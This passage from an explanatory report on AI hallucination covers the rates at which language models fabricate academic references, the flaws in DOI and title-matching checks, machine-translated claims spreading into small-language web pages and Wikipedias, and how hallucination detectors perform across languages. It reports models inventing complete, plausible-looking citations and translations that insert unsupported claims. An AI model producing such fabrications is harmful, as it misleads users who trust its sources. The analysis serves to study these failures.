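Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 percent, but it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. Of the responses that gave a reference, 21.3 percent (10.2 / 47.9) were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0 percent, so it was less likely than Opus 4.8 to invent a reference when it gave one. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate and never supplied a real paper with a working identifier.

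For the five models released in 2026, 35.3 percent of responses were fabricated and 31.8 percent were correct in every field. Across all 26 models, the figures were 55.4 and 14.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 54.6 percent of responses correct in every field, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1 percent. The fabrication rates may be higher than a typical user would see, because 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference when they were published, and some of them may make claims that no real paper fits well. The models weren't repeating those published fabrications, since the titles they invented bore little resemblance to them.

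Older figures still circulate widely. In a 2023 test, 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and 46.8 percent were fabricated. The two GPT-4 results show how much the task matters, so the difference between 18 percent in 2023 and 35.3 percent in 2026 doesn't show that models have become worse. Newer versions don't always fabricate less, however. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

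Search should help, but it does not guarantee correct references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can still corrupt a record while copying it into the answer. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025) tested the free versions of eight chatbots in *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*. Grok and DeepSeek invented no references, while Copilot, Perplexity and Claude invented the most. Perplexity is a search product, so web access evidently wasn't enough to prevent invented references. According to ScienceAlert, a later test of five chatbots on 50 health questions found that none reliably gave a fully accurate list of references.

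### References about ten countries

In *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025) tested whether fabrication depends on the country a user asks about. Their topic was how people look for and use information, which scholars study in many countries. Five prompts each requested 20 journal articles about a named country, with a digital object identifier (DOI) for each. A DOI is a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article so that a link containing it always leads to the article.

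The team sent the prompts to four models that are small or old by current standards: DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With ten countries, that makes 4,000 requested references, of which the models supplied 3,451. A program then looked up each DOI in Crossref, a registry that many academic publishers use, and calculated

HR = N_invalid / N_DOI

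where N_DOI is the number of references with a DOI and N_invalid is the number of those DOIs that Crossref didn't recognize.

The rate was about 48 percent for the United Kingdom and 50 percent for South Korea, but above 80 percent for India and Bangladesh. Gemini's rate for Bangladesh was close to 100 percent. That figure is based on only about 55 references, because Gemini typically returned 11 of the 20 requested. Across all countries, the paper's statistical tests cover 3,248 references with a DOI, of which 1,172 had a valid one, implying a rate of about 64 percent.

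Kim and colleagues scored the references for completeness, with one point each for an author, title, year, journal and DOI, and every country averaged at least 4.85 out of 5. India and Bangladesh had some of the highest completeness scores along with the highest rates of invalid DOIs, so a reader can't take a complete reference as a sign that the work exists.

The study varied the country but used only English prompts, so its result is closer to a knowledge effect than a language effect. It included no low-income countries and only three lower-middle-income ones (India, Kenya and Bangladesh).

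Part of the difference may come from how much research exists on each country. Each model had to supply 100 articles per country, and 100 suitable articles with DOIs are much easier to find for Britain than for Bangladesh. Kim and colleagues chose the topic because they thought every country had enough research on it, but they didn't report how many articles each country had.

### References requested in a low-resource language

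No published study appears to have asked models for references in a low-resource language and then checked whether the works exist. *Generative AI chatbots for reliable cancer information* (Menz, Modi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the multilingual abilities and references of seven chatbots, but on medical questions, where the important sources are international. Nguyen and colleagues asked for sources in Twi and Nepali, but they counted the web addresses without opening them.

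The result of such a study is hard to predict. A model asked in Yorùbá might list the same well-known English works as it would in English, so the query language would make little difference. Or it might try to give Yorùbá titles, of which it could recall very few. The study would need to request references on the same topics in both languages and judge references to local and international works separately.

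### Looking up the identifier and the title

The simplest check is to look up the DOI, as Kim and colleagues did. This takes little time or effort, but the DOI may belong to a different work from the one in the reference. Topaz and colleagues found a reference with the exact title of a real heart study and an identifier for a paper on orthodontics. A reference with an invented title can also include another paper's working DOI.

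Publishers number articles in a predictable way, so a model can easily give an invented reference another article's DOI by accident. The DOI of the ten-country study, for example, ends in the journal's name, *Publications*, followed by 13040049, for volume 13, issue 4, article 49. A model that has learned this pattern and writes 48 at the end would probably produce the valid DOI of an unrelated article. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such cases and therefore probably underestimates fabrication.

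The formula can also overestimate fabrication. Crossref is only one of several agencies that register DOIs, so a working DOI from another agency could fail the lookup. Many real articles also have no DOI. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that 45 percent of the references in one issue of a Kenyan medical journal lacked one. If a model names such an article and leaves the DOI blank, the formula excludes it. But the prompts required a DOI for every article, and a model that invents one makes a real article look fabricated.

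A more careful check compares the title, authors and year with databases of published work. Naser searched three of them, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored each candidate out of 100:

score = 60 × T + 20 × A + 20 × Y

T is the share of words that the two titles have in common, A is the overlap between the authors, and Y is the agreement between the years. A score of at least 80 counts as confirmed and 65 to 79 as probable. Naser's main results count everything below 80 as hallucinated. The formula has some odd consequences:

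- A real work with the exact title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, so it counts as hallucinated.
- An invented title that shares half its words with a real one, and has the real authors and year, scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, which is a probable match.
- A real Yorùbá article whose title the model gives in English scores at most 40, if the database holds only the Yorùbá title and the two share no words.

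The share of references counted as hallucinated depends heavily on the cutoff score. With a cutoff of 80, 41.7 percent of all 69,557 references count as hallucinated. With a cutoff of 65, only 17.4 percent do, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 56.8 to 22.8 percent. To check which figure is more accurate, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of the references. It found that 71 of 75 probable matches were real, as were 8 of 75 references that had scored below 65. The lower figure is a much better estimate of how many of the works don't exist, while the higher one includes thousands of real works cited with wrong details.

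People make errors of detail too. Naser's own paper attributes the ten-country study to Mugaanyi and colleagues, when Kim, Kipchumba and Min wrote it.

Topaz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching four indexes for the title alone and reviewing close matches by hand, so a real title with the wrong authors counted as a real paper. Broad coverage also helped, since OpenAlex found 548 real works from outside biomedicine. But the method still treats a title as fabricated if none of the four indexes lists it.

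### Asking the model again

Agrawal and colleagues proposed a check that needs no database. In the direct version, they ask the model ten times whether a paper exists and score the share of "yes" answers. In the indirect version, they ask who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and score the average overlap between the lists of names. If the model has learned the reference, it should give the same names each time.

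One of their examples is a supposed survey called "Communication Complexity and Applications". In one session the model attributed it to Braverman, Garg, Pankratov and Weinstein, and in another to Gelles, Moitra and Sahai. The lists have no names in common, so the title is probably invented.

For GPT-4, the indirect questions had an area under the curve of 0.878, and the best direct question had 0.887. This is the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing would give 0.5. Combining the two kinds of question worked best. Agrawal and colleagues still call the method only partly reliable and too expensive for practical use.

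Checking whether a model names the same authors each time it is asked can miss invented references and reject real ones. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. The answers were consistent because Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book with a similar title, *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model may also recall a real title but not its authors, so its answers may differ between sessions. Niimi's results suggest that this would be common for works with few citations, which would put local research at a disadvantage.

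Comparing models with one another has the same weakness, although agreement between them is good evidence that a work exists. In Naser's audit, 95.6 percent of the titles that three or more models gave matched a real work, compared with 16.5 percent of those that only one model gave. But models are most likely to agree on famous works, so a user who kept only the titles that several models gave would lose the little-known local article they were looking for.

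### Invented references in published papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies about 300 papers published at computational linguistics conferences that contain fabricated references. One, from a 2025 machine translation conference, cites a nonexistent study of "subword segmentation strategies for low-resource neural machine translation" and gives four authors, page numbers and a link for it.

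In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search matched 95.1 percent to a known title. They then removed references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar reduced this share further.

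Non-English journals are a known source of false alarms in searches for invented references, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted as invented only the increase in unmatched references since chatbots became common. By August 2025 the increase was between 0.21 and 0.39 percent of references in three of their four collections, and 1.91 percent in the fourth, which covers social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

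Subtracting the earlier rate removes ordinary errors as long as their rate stays constant. If more authors began to cite literature that the databases don't cover, the method would count the change as fabrication. The method also can't determine whether a particular reference is real. An invented reference would count as genuine if enough authors copied it from one another, because a title passes the final search if several papers cite it.

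### A real article that fails and an invented one that passes

Suppose a model lists ten articles about birth rates in Nigeria, each with a DOI, and three of the articles don't exist. The correct fabrication rate is 30 percent. A lookup that tests only whether the DOI works would give these results:

| Articles | Do they exist? | DOI that the model gives | Result of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
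| 5 international articles | Yes | The right one | Real |
| 2 articles in a Nigerian university journal that registers no DOIs | Yes | Invented | Fake |
| 2 invented articles | No | Belongs to another paper | Real |
| 1 invented article | No | Invented | Fake |

Three DOIs fail, so the lookup gives a rate of 30 percent for the ten articles. This figure is correct only by luck, because the lookup misclassified four of the articles and the errors cancelled out.

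Suppose the model produces a similar list about Britain, again with three invented articles. The two articles from a local university journal have DOIs this time, and the model gives them correctly. Only one DOI fails, so the lookup reports 10 percent. The model invented the same number of articles for both countries, but the lookup's figure for Nigeria is three times as high.

Comparing each title with the databases exposes the two invented articles that have working DOIs. The British rate rises to 30 percent, which is correct. If the databases don't cover the university journal, its two real articles still count as fake, and the Nigerian rate rises to 50 percent, which is less accurate than before. The difference between the countries is still 20 percentage points. Errors like these could account for some of the difference that Kim and colleagues found between countries, although their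 data don't show how much.

Zhao, Tang and Qian treat missing records more cautiously, labeling a reference "unresolved" when the databases neither confirm nor rule it out. Between 36 and 61 percent of the references in their audit got this label, and when they checked 100 references by hand, they found that many of the unresolved ones were fabricated. "Unresolved" would be the right label for the two articles in the Nigerian journal until someone checked its back issues.

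## Unverified claims that enter a language by translation

A reference can exist and support a statement without giving the reader any more reason to believe it. For example, an assistant answering a Yorùbá speaker might cite a real Yorùbá page that is an unchecked machine translation of an English website. The reader could then mistake the page for local confirmation of the English website's claim.

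### How a test result lost its condition

In *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, Voss (November 2026) wrote that language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33 and nearly 60 percent, and credited the figures to a 2025 study from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In that study, *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured these rates on sentences they had picked because a model had already failed on them. Voss left out that condition, so the result of a deliberately hard test reads like an everyday error rate.

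The rest of the route is imaginary, but it might look like this:

1. A health website runs Voss's article through a translator and publishes it in Yorùbá, without naming the study.
2. A search engine indexes the Yorùbá page, and an AI company collects it as training data.
3. A nurse in Ibadan asks an assistant in Yorùbá whether AI translation is safe for a patient leaflet. The assistant answers that up to 60 percent of AI translations contain hallucinations, and cites both the English article and the Yorùbá page.

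The nurse sees two sources in two languages, but both repeat the same misreading of a study that didn't test any low-resource language. Researchers and Wikipedia editors have separately documented some steps of this process, but it is still conjecture that a single false statement goes through all of them.

### How often translation changes the content

Wu and colleagues' own data suggest a much lower everyday rate. They had four models translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages with plenty of text online, producing about 16 million translations. Linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 translations. The true rate may be higher, because they checked only translations that at least two of three judge models had flagged. The confirmed rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24 percent. The 33 to 58 percent comes from a second round,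 in which 17 models translated only the sentences that had led to those 5,435 hallucinations. One small model reached 84 percent.

Many of the failures would be obvious to a reader. About two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's failures were translations into the wrong language, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese. Additions are harder to notice. In one example, the speaker in the English text "got" a television box, but in the Chinese translation the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Additions made up 68.8 percent of the hallucinations from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

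None of the study's four categories covers omissions. A translation of Voss's article that dropped the word "Alibaba" or turned "up to 60 percent" into "60 percent" would have passed. *HalOmi* (2023), an earlier collection of hand-checked translations that includes Yorùbá, marks omissions, but its translations came from an older system. We can therefore only guess how often current models drop a source or a hedge when translating into Yorùbá.

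Ordinary error rates also depend on the system. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports hallucinations in 0.127 percent of translations by ALMA-7B-R, a language model adapted for translation, and in 1.73 percent by NLLB-3.3B, an older kind of translation system.

The rates can be far higher in languages with little text. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked five language models' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, which is spoken in Bangladesh and northeastern India. With ordinary prompts, 15 to 17 percent of the translations typically contained hallucinated or inconsistent content. Adding guidance about Sylheti to the prompt reduced this to between 12.6 and 13.8 percent. The annotators counted any inconsistency in meaning, a broader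 category than Wu and colleagues used, so the gap between the studies exaggerates the difference between the languages.

The worst results come from *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), which tested machine translation (MT) of health and emergency text. Every model did very badly on Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken mainly in northeastern Nigeria. In many cases a model invented its entire output for a set of medical conversations. Some inventions were on topic, many had religious themes, and others contained misinformation. The researchers examined only translations into English, which models write best, so the models probably failed to understand the originals. Systems for some other languages were borderline usable.

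Readers can easily notice nonsense about religion in a medical conversation. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), language models also make small, fluent additions to otherwise faithful translations. These are harder to notice, and a reader who has only the translation can't check it against the original.

### Translated articles with the wrong sources

Wikipedia editors have caught translations that changed an article's sources, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people a monthly stipend to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. A draft on the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a book page that doesn't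 mention the family. Paragraphs added to an article on the 1879 French Senate election cited unrelated sources.

Lebleu's check shows that this happens but not how often, because it covered only a few of the more than 1,500 articles the association says it has published. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, acknowledged the errors. He said translators must check their text against the cited sources and will now also have a second model compare each draft with the original. The editors decided to block any of these translators who receives four warnings within six months and then adds another claim that its source doesn't support.

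Editors also complained about the translators' poor English, so at least some of these articles were for the English edition, which has the most people to check new pages. The same errors would probably last much longer in an edition with only a few active editors.

### How much of the web is translated

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages by which were translations of one another, then counted the languages in each group. The quality scores in the table come from a program that estimates how good a translation is. The last column shows how many of the English sentences were conversation or opinion.

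| Languages in the group | Share of sentences (%) | Quality score | Conversation and opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 29.7 | 72.7 | 29.9 |
| 5 to 7 | 15.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| 8 or more | 11.7 | 68.3 | 40.1 |

Translations tend to be worse when a sentence appears in more languages, which suggests that machines produced most of the translations in the larger groups. In the ten languages with the least text, sentences with a translation appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text. Thompson and colleagues conclude that in smaller languages, machines produced most of the translated text and a large part of all web text.

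The conclusion is plausible, but it isn't backed by a percentage for any low-resource language. The quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. For the 36 languages with the least text, the researchers didn't have the total number of sentences, so they couldn't calculate what share had a translation. Among sentences that have any translation, 57.1 percent are in three or more languages, according to the sum of the table's last three rows. This figure is easy to misread as the share of the web that is machine-translated, but only 9.4 percent of all English sentences had a translation, and some of those were presumably the originals.

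Small languages are more exposed to unverified claims in translations because the same number of translated sentences makes up a larger share of their text. Suppose a company translates a million English sentences into each of two languages, one with a billion sentences already online and the other with a million. The translations then make up 0.1 percent of the text in the first language and half of the text in the second.

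The material also tends to be poor before anyone translates it. Thompson and colleagues looked for the sources of 100 conversation and opinion sentences that appeared in many languages, and found that most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that website owners write such articles in English and translate them in bulk to earn advertising money.

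All of this describes the web before ChatGPT. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect the pattern in languages that no machine translation system supported at the time. Many of those languages have since lost that accidental protection, because Google Translate now covers 249 languages and varieties.

### Small Wikipedias full of machine text

Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 percent of articles were uncorrected machine translations, MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025. The volunteers know these editions well, but their estimates are impressions, and a random sample could give a different result.

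The same article described the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Pam (2025), *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, reproduces the article's opening, about Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic. When Wehr took over the edition around 2021, it had about 1,500 articles, and he began by deleting nearly all of them. Many pages looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were unreadable or wrong, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*. One listed Canada's population as 41.

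The Wikimedia Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of editions, agreed on September 12, 2025, to close the Greenlandic edition. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, notes that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. The committee attributes the machine-made text first to experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later to tools such as Google Translate. Google Translate added Greenlandic only in June 2024, so it can't have produced the pages that Wehr first deleted. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, where volunteers develop trial editions. In March 2026, Wikipedia listed 345 active editions and 16 closed ones.

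Machine-made articles don't always come from translation. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reviewed a 2021 study of Wikipedia editions in Low German and five other European minority languages. The Low German Wikipedia grew from 27,342 articles to 85,467 in about three years, while its active users rose only from 52 to 70. As in Waray, automated programs had written more than half of the articles in every edition examined except Ladin. The reviewer says the study's publisher has a reputation as predatory, meaning that it charges authors without proper review. Article-writing programs usually fill a template from a database, so they are unlikely to garble the grammar, but one wrong number in the database can reach many languages.

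### From the page back to the model

AI developers are known to collect such pages. Thompson and colleagues' sentences came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. Developers also typically repeat high-quality sources, including Wikipedia, several times during training. This makes sense for the English Wikipedia, but repeating the Greenlandic edition could have meant repeating the worst text available in that language.

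It is less clear how much this changes a model's answers. The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues showed that a small model learned facts from text in a particular language, and models presumably learn false claims the same way. But each repetition of a statement changes a model only slightly, so the Yorùbá article about the 60 percent would probably have to be copied many times to have an effect.

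A translation model that learns from broken Greenlandic may produce more of it, which people publish and the next model learns from. Thompson and colleagues warn that machine-translated data could make models less fluent and more prone to hallucinate, and the Language Committee worried about harm to the language itself. Neither measured a model getting worse for this reason, and developers can interrupt this cycle by filtering their data.

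Translated claims can return much more quickly through search, because a page only needs to be indexed. Search products already cite translated pages in Twi and Spanish, and Ki and colleagues found that models often favor documents in the language of the question. A search product could therefore cite a Yorùbá translation even if the English original was available.

### Why a translation adds no confirmation

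Two sources are stronger evidence than one only if the second could have disagreed. This follows from the usual rule for updating a belief:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of seeing the page if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false at first, and that websites are four times as likely to publish it if it is true. One English page raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:1 to 4:1. An independent page in the local language raises them to 16:1. A machine translation of the English page leaves them at 4:1, because the program is just as likely to translate a false claim as a true one.

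| What the reader has seen | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The English page | 4:1 | 80% |
| The English page and an independent local page | 16:1 | 94% |
| The English page and its machine translation | 4:1 | 80% |
| The English page and a translation by someone who removes half of all false claims | 8:1 | 89% |

A translator who checks the facts does add evidence, as the last row shows. The nurse in Ibadan can't tell which row applies, because machine-translated pages are seldom labeled as such. If the nurse treats the Yorùbá page as independent, the claim seems 94 percent likely when the evidence supports only 80 percent.

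The number of languages an article appears in can be just as misleading. In 2025 the Wikipedia editor Grnrchst investigated the article that existed in the most languages and traced its spread to apparent self-promotion by its subject.

### What readers gain from translation

Without a translated page, many readers would have no page at all. Google found nothing for more than half of the medical searches in Basque described earlier, but always found something in English. A translated page about treating dehydration can help someone who can't read English, even if it isn't an independent source. If the original is reliable and the translation is faithful, the reader benefits from whatever checking went into the original. Even Nigeria's newest official birth rate depends on translated survey questions.

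Translation can also work well for reference material when speakers of the language control it. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how a collective in El Salvador spent several years preparing an edition in Nawat, an Indigenous language. The collective trained new contributors and held workshops on coining words and using a translation platform. To leave the Incubator, an edition needs an interface in its own language and a core group of volunteers. The Greenlandic edition had almost no Greenlandic editors, although Greenlandic has far more speakers than Nawat. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers of language technology for Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, also want the community to keep control of that technology.

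Whether an unchecked translation is better than nothing depends heavily on the language. Take a leaflet of 20 sentences, and assume that an error in one sentence doesn't make an error in another more likely. At ALMA-7B-R's rate, the chance of at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.00127)^20 = 2.5 percent

At a rate of 15 percent, as in Sylheti, it is

1 − (1 − 0.15)^20 = 96 percent

Some of the Sylheti errors would be harmless, but a wrong dose might not be. A nurse who rejected AI translation because of the 60 percent figure would probably be making a mistake if the leaflet were for Spanish speakers. Rejecting it for Kanuri would be right, but not because of that figure. A colleague who speaks Yorùbá could check the 20 sentences against the English in a few minutes.

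## How false answers and unsupported citations are measured across languages

To measure error rates across 30 languages, researchers need tens of thousands of answers judged. Qualified judges for every language are scarce and expensive, so many researchers use a program instead.

Two studies that used this method reached different conclusions about whether models hallucinate more in languages with less text online. One found no relationship. The other, excluding a very small model, found hallucinations in 18 to 27 percent of Icelandic answers and 1 to 3 percent of English ones. The tasks explain part of the difference, since one study tested models' stored knowledge and the other tested whether they kept to a given text. Errors by the judging programs may explain much of the rest.

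### Counting hallucinated words in 30 languages

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš tested 11 open-weight models from six families, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions about Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, and the models answered them at length from stored knowledge. A detector then compared each answer with the opening section of the article and flagged tokens (words or pieces of words) as hallucinated. To build the detector, the researchers took about 30,000 English examples with deliberate errors, machine-translated them into all 30 languages, and trained Llama 3 8B on the results.

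The detector sometimes flags sound text and sometimes misses a hallucination. Its precision, P, is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated. Its recall, R, is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. If it flags D tokens out of N, the estimated hallucination rate is

rate = (P × D) / (R × N) × 100 percent

Multiplying by precision (P) removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by recall (R) adds back the expected misses. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens in German and the detector flags 1,000 of them as hallucinated. On German passages that people had labeled, the detector's precision was 0.582 and its recall 0.741. About 582 of the flags are therefore correct, and these make up about 74.1 percent of all the hallucinated tokens. The total is then about 785 tokens, a hallucination rate of 7.9 percent.

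Each model's average rate was between 7 and 12 percent. Sindhi had the lowest rate (5.83 percent), although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and Hebrew had the highest (16.81 percent). Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so they produced more hallucinated tokens in total, but not at a higher rate.

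### How good was the detector?

To measure precision and recall, ul Islam and colleagues needed passages with known errors, so they had GPT-4 write passages in every language and insert errors. In five languages, they also paid people to mark the errors without seeing what GPT-4 had changed. The table compares the detector's F1 score on the two sets of labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 100 is perfect. The last two columns give P / R, by which the formula multiplies the detector's count.

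| Language | F1, GPT-4's labels | F1, human labels | P / R, GPT-4's labels | P / R, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The detector did much worse on the human labels in every language. GPT-4 had also produced the errors in the detector's training data, so the detector had probably learned to recognize GPT-4's style of error. Even the human labels are biased toward GPT-4's, because the researchers rejected annotators who agreed with it on less than 40 percent of a short trial. Where five people had labeled the same passage, the researchers kept the labels of the one who agreed with GPT-4 most.

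Ul Islam and colleagues reply that the absolute scores don't matter, because the formula uses only the ratio of precision to recall. In the German example, GPT-4's labels would give a rate of 10.4 percent instead of 7.9. They also compared the two sets of estimates for three models in the five languages and found a correlation of 0.83, which they cite to justify using GPT-4's labels in the other 25. But both estimates start from the same count of flagged tokens and multiply it by slightly different ratios, so they would correlate even if both ratios were wrong.

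The detector found only 33 percent of GPT-4's errors in Hebrew, so the formula multiplies its count by 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Without this correction, the rates would be roughly 6.7 percent of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9 percent in Sindhi. Most of the gap between these two languages, the highest and lowest in the study, therefore comes from the correction, which nobody checked against human labels for either language.

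### Why precision does not carry over

The formula also assumes that the detector is as precise on real answers as on the test passages. When hallucinations are rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms, so its precision is lower. GPT-4 inserted an average of between four and five errors into test passages of three to five sentences, and real answers probably contain fewer.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect. In every case, the detector catches 80 percent of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The test passages contain 300 hallucinated tokens per 1,000, while the model's actual output contains 50 per 1,000 in language A and 150 in language B.

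| Per 1,000 tokens | Test passages | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hallucinated | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 40 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 95 | 85 |
| All flagged | 310 | 135 | 205 |
| Estimate from the formula | 300 | 131 | 198 |

On the test passages, precision is 240 / 310 = 0.77, and the formula gives the right answer. On real answers, it gives 13.1 percent for language A, where the true rate is 5 percent, and 19.8 percent for language B, where the true rate is 15 percent. The model hallucinates three times as often in B as in A, but the estimate for B is only about one and a half times the estimate for A. This error could easily hide a real difference between languages.

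Two design choices also make it harder to find a difference. The researchers dropped Hausa, Amharic, Aymara and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test passages, and one would expect smaller models to do badly in those languages too. The researchers also took each language's questions from its own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions are about subjects that Sindhi editors had covered in some depth, and the facts tested differ between languages.

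An answer can also be useless even if it has few false claims per token. When the researchers read 60 German and Arabic answers from one model, 10 percent repeated words or sentences and 5 percent amounted to "I don't know", neither of which adds many false claims. The study is therefore weak evidence that users of different languages get equally reliable answers, but it is a useful warning against assuming that every error rate rises smoothly as the amount of text in a language falls.

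### Icelandic answers from a supplied text

Thoresen and Smart gave models an easier task. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer word for word, so a model only had to find it. They trained a separate detector for each language on correct answers and on false ones that GPT-5-mini had written, then ran it on the models' answers to 1,000 questions per language. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token.

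| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito-Qwen 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

These are faithfulness errors, so a model that ignored the passage and gave a correct fact from memory would count as hallucinating. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many facts models know in Icelandic. They are more relevant to retrieval, because they suggest an Icelandic speaker could get a wrong answer even when the search finds the right page.

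They don't directly contradict the 30-language study, either. A model might be equally unreliable from memory in English and Icelandic but much better at reading English. That would be consistent with both results, though the tests of stored knowledge in Nigerian languages suggest otherwise.

### False alarms and split words

Thoresen and Smart didn't correct their rates for the detector's precision and recall, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less text. In a test on synthetic errors, the detector labeled about 90 percent of tokens correctly in Danish and German. Thoresen and Smart didn't publish accuracy scores for Icelandic.

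If Cogito-Qwen made errors in only 1 percent of its Icelandic answers, as in English, the detector would have to flag about one in six correct answers to reach the reported 18 percent. That rate is high but possible. The correct answers in the detector's training data were copied straight from the passage, and Icelandic nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence. If the model changed a name's ending to fit its own sentence, the name would no longer match the passage exactly, and the detector might flag it as an error.

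Language models also split unfamiliar words into more pieces, so the same answer may have more tokens in Icelandic than in English. If the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of tokens, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct answer is

- 1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8 percent for an answer of 4 tokens
- 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3 percent for an answer of 10 tokens

Thoresen and Smart suggest that splitting inflates the share of flagged tokens. In this simple case, that share stays at 2 percent, and splitting inflates the share of flagged answers instead. The larger models' share of flagged tokens was 15 to 20 percent in Icelandic and 1 to 2 percent in English, so splitting alone can't explain the gap. Either the models are less faithful in Icelandic or the detector is considerably worse in that language. Checking a few hundred Icelandic answers by hand would help a lot in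 determining which.

### Other things that studies call hallucination

Some studies of hallucination measure something other than false answers. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested models on casual conversation in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and concluded that they hallucinate far less in Mandarin. In one of their examples, a model was asked how old someone's children were and replied that it would be happy to help. That reply is irrelevant, but it contains no false fact.

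They scored replies with several automatic measures, which often disagree. On one set of Hindi conversations, GPT-4o got 99.9 out of 100 on a consistency classifier but 8.1 on a natural language inference test, which uses a model to predict whether one text follows from another. On the same set, GPT-3.5 did better on the inference test in Hindi (55.1) than in Mandarin (26.8), the reverse of the paper's conclusion. Many good replies to small talk don't follow from the reference reply, so a low score may not mean the reply is false. *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) used similar measures for questions in Armenian and Burmese, but added human checks.

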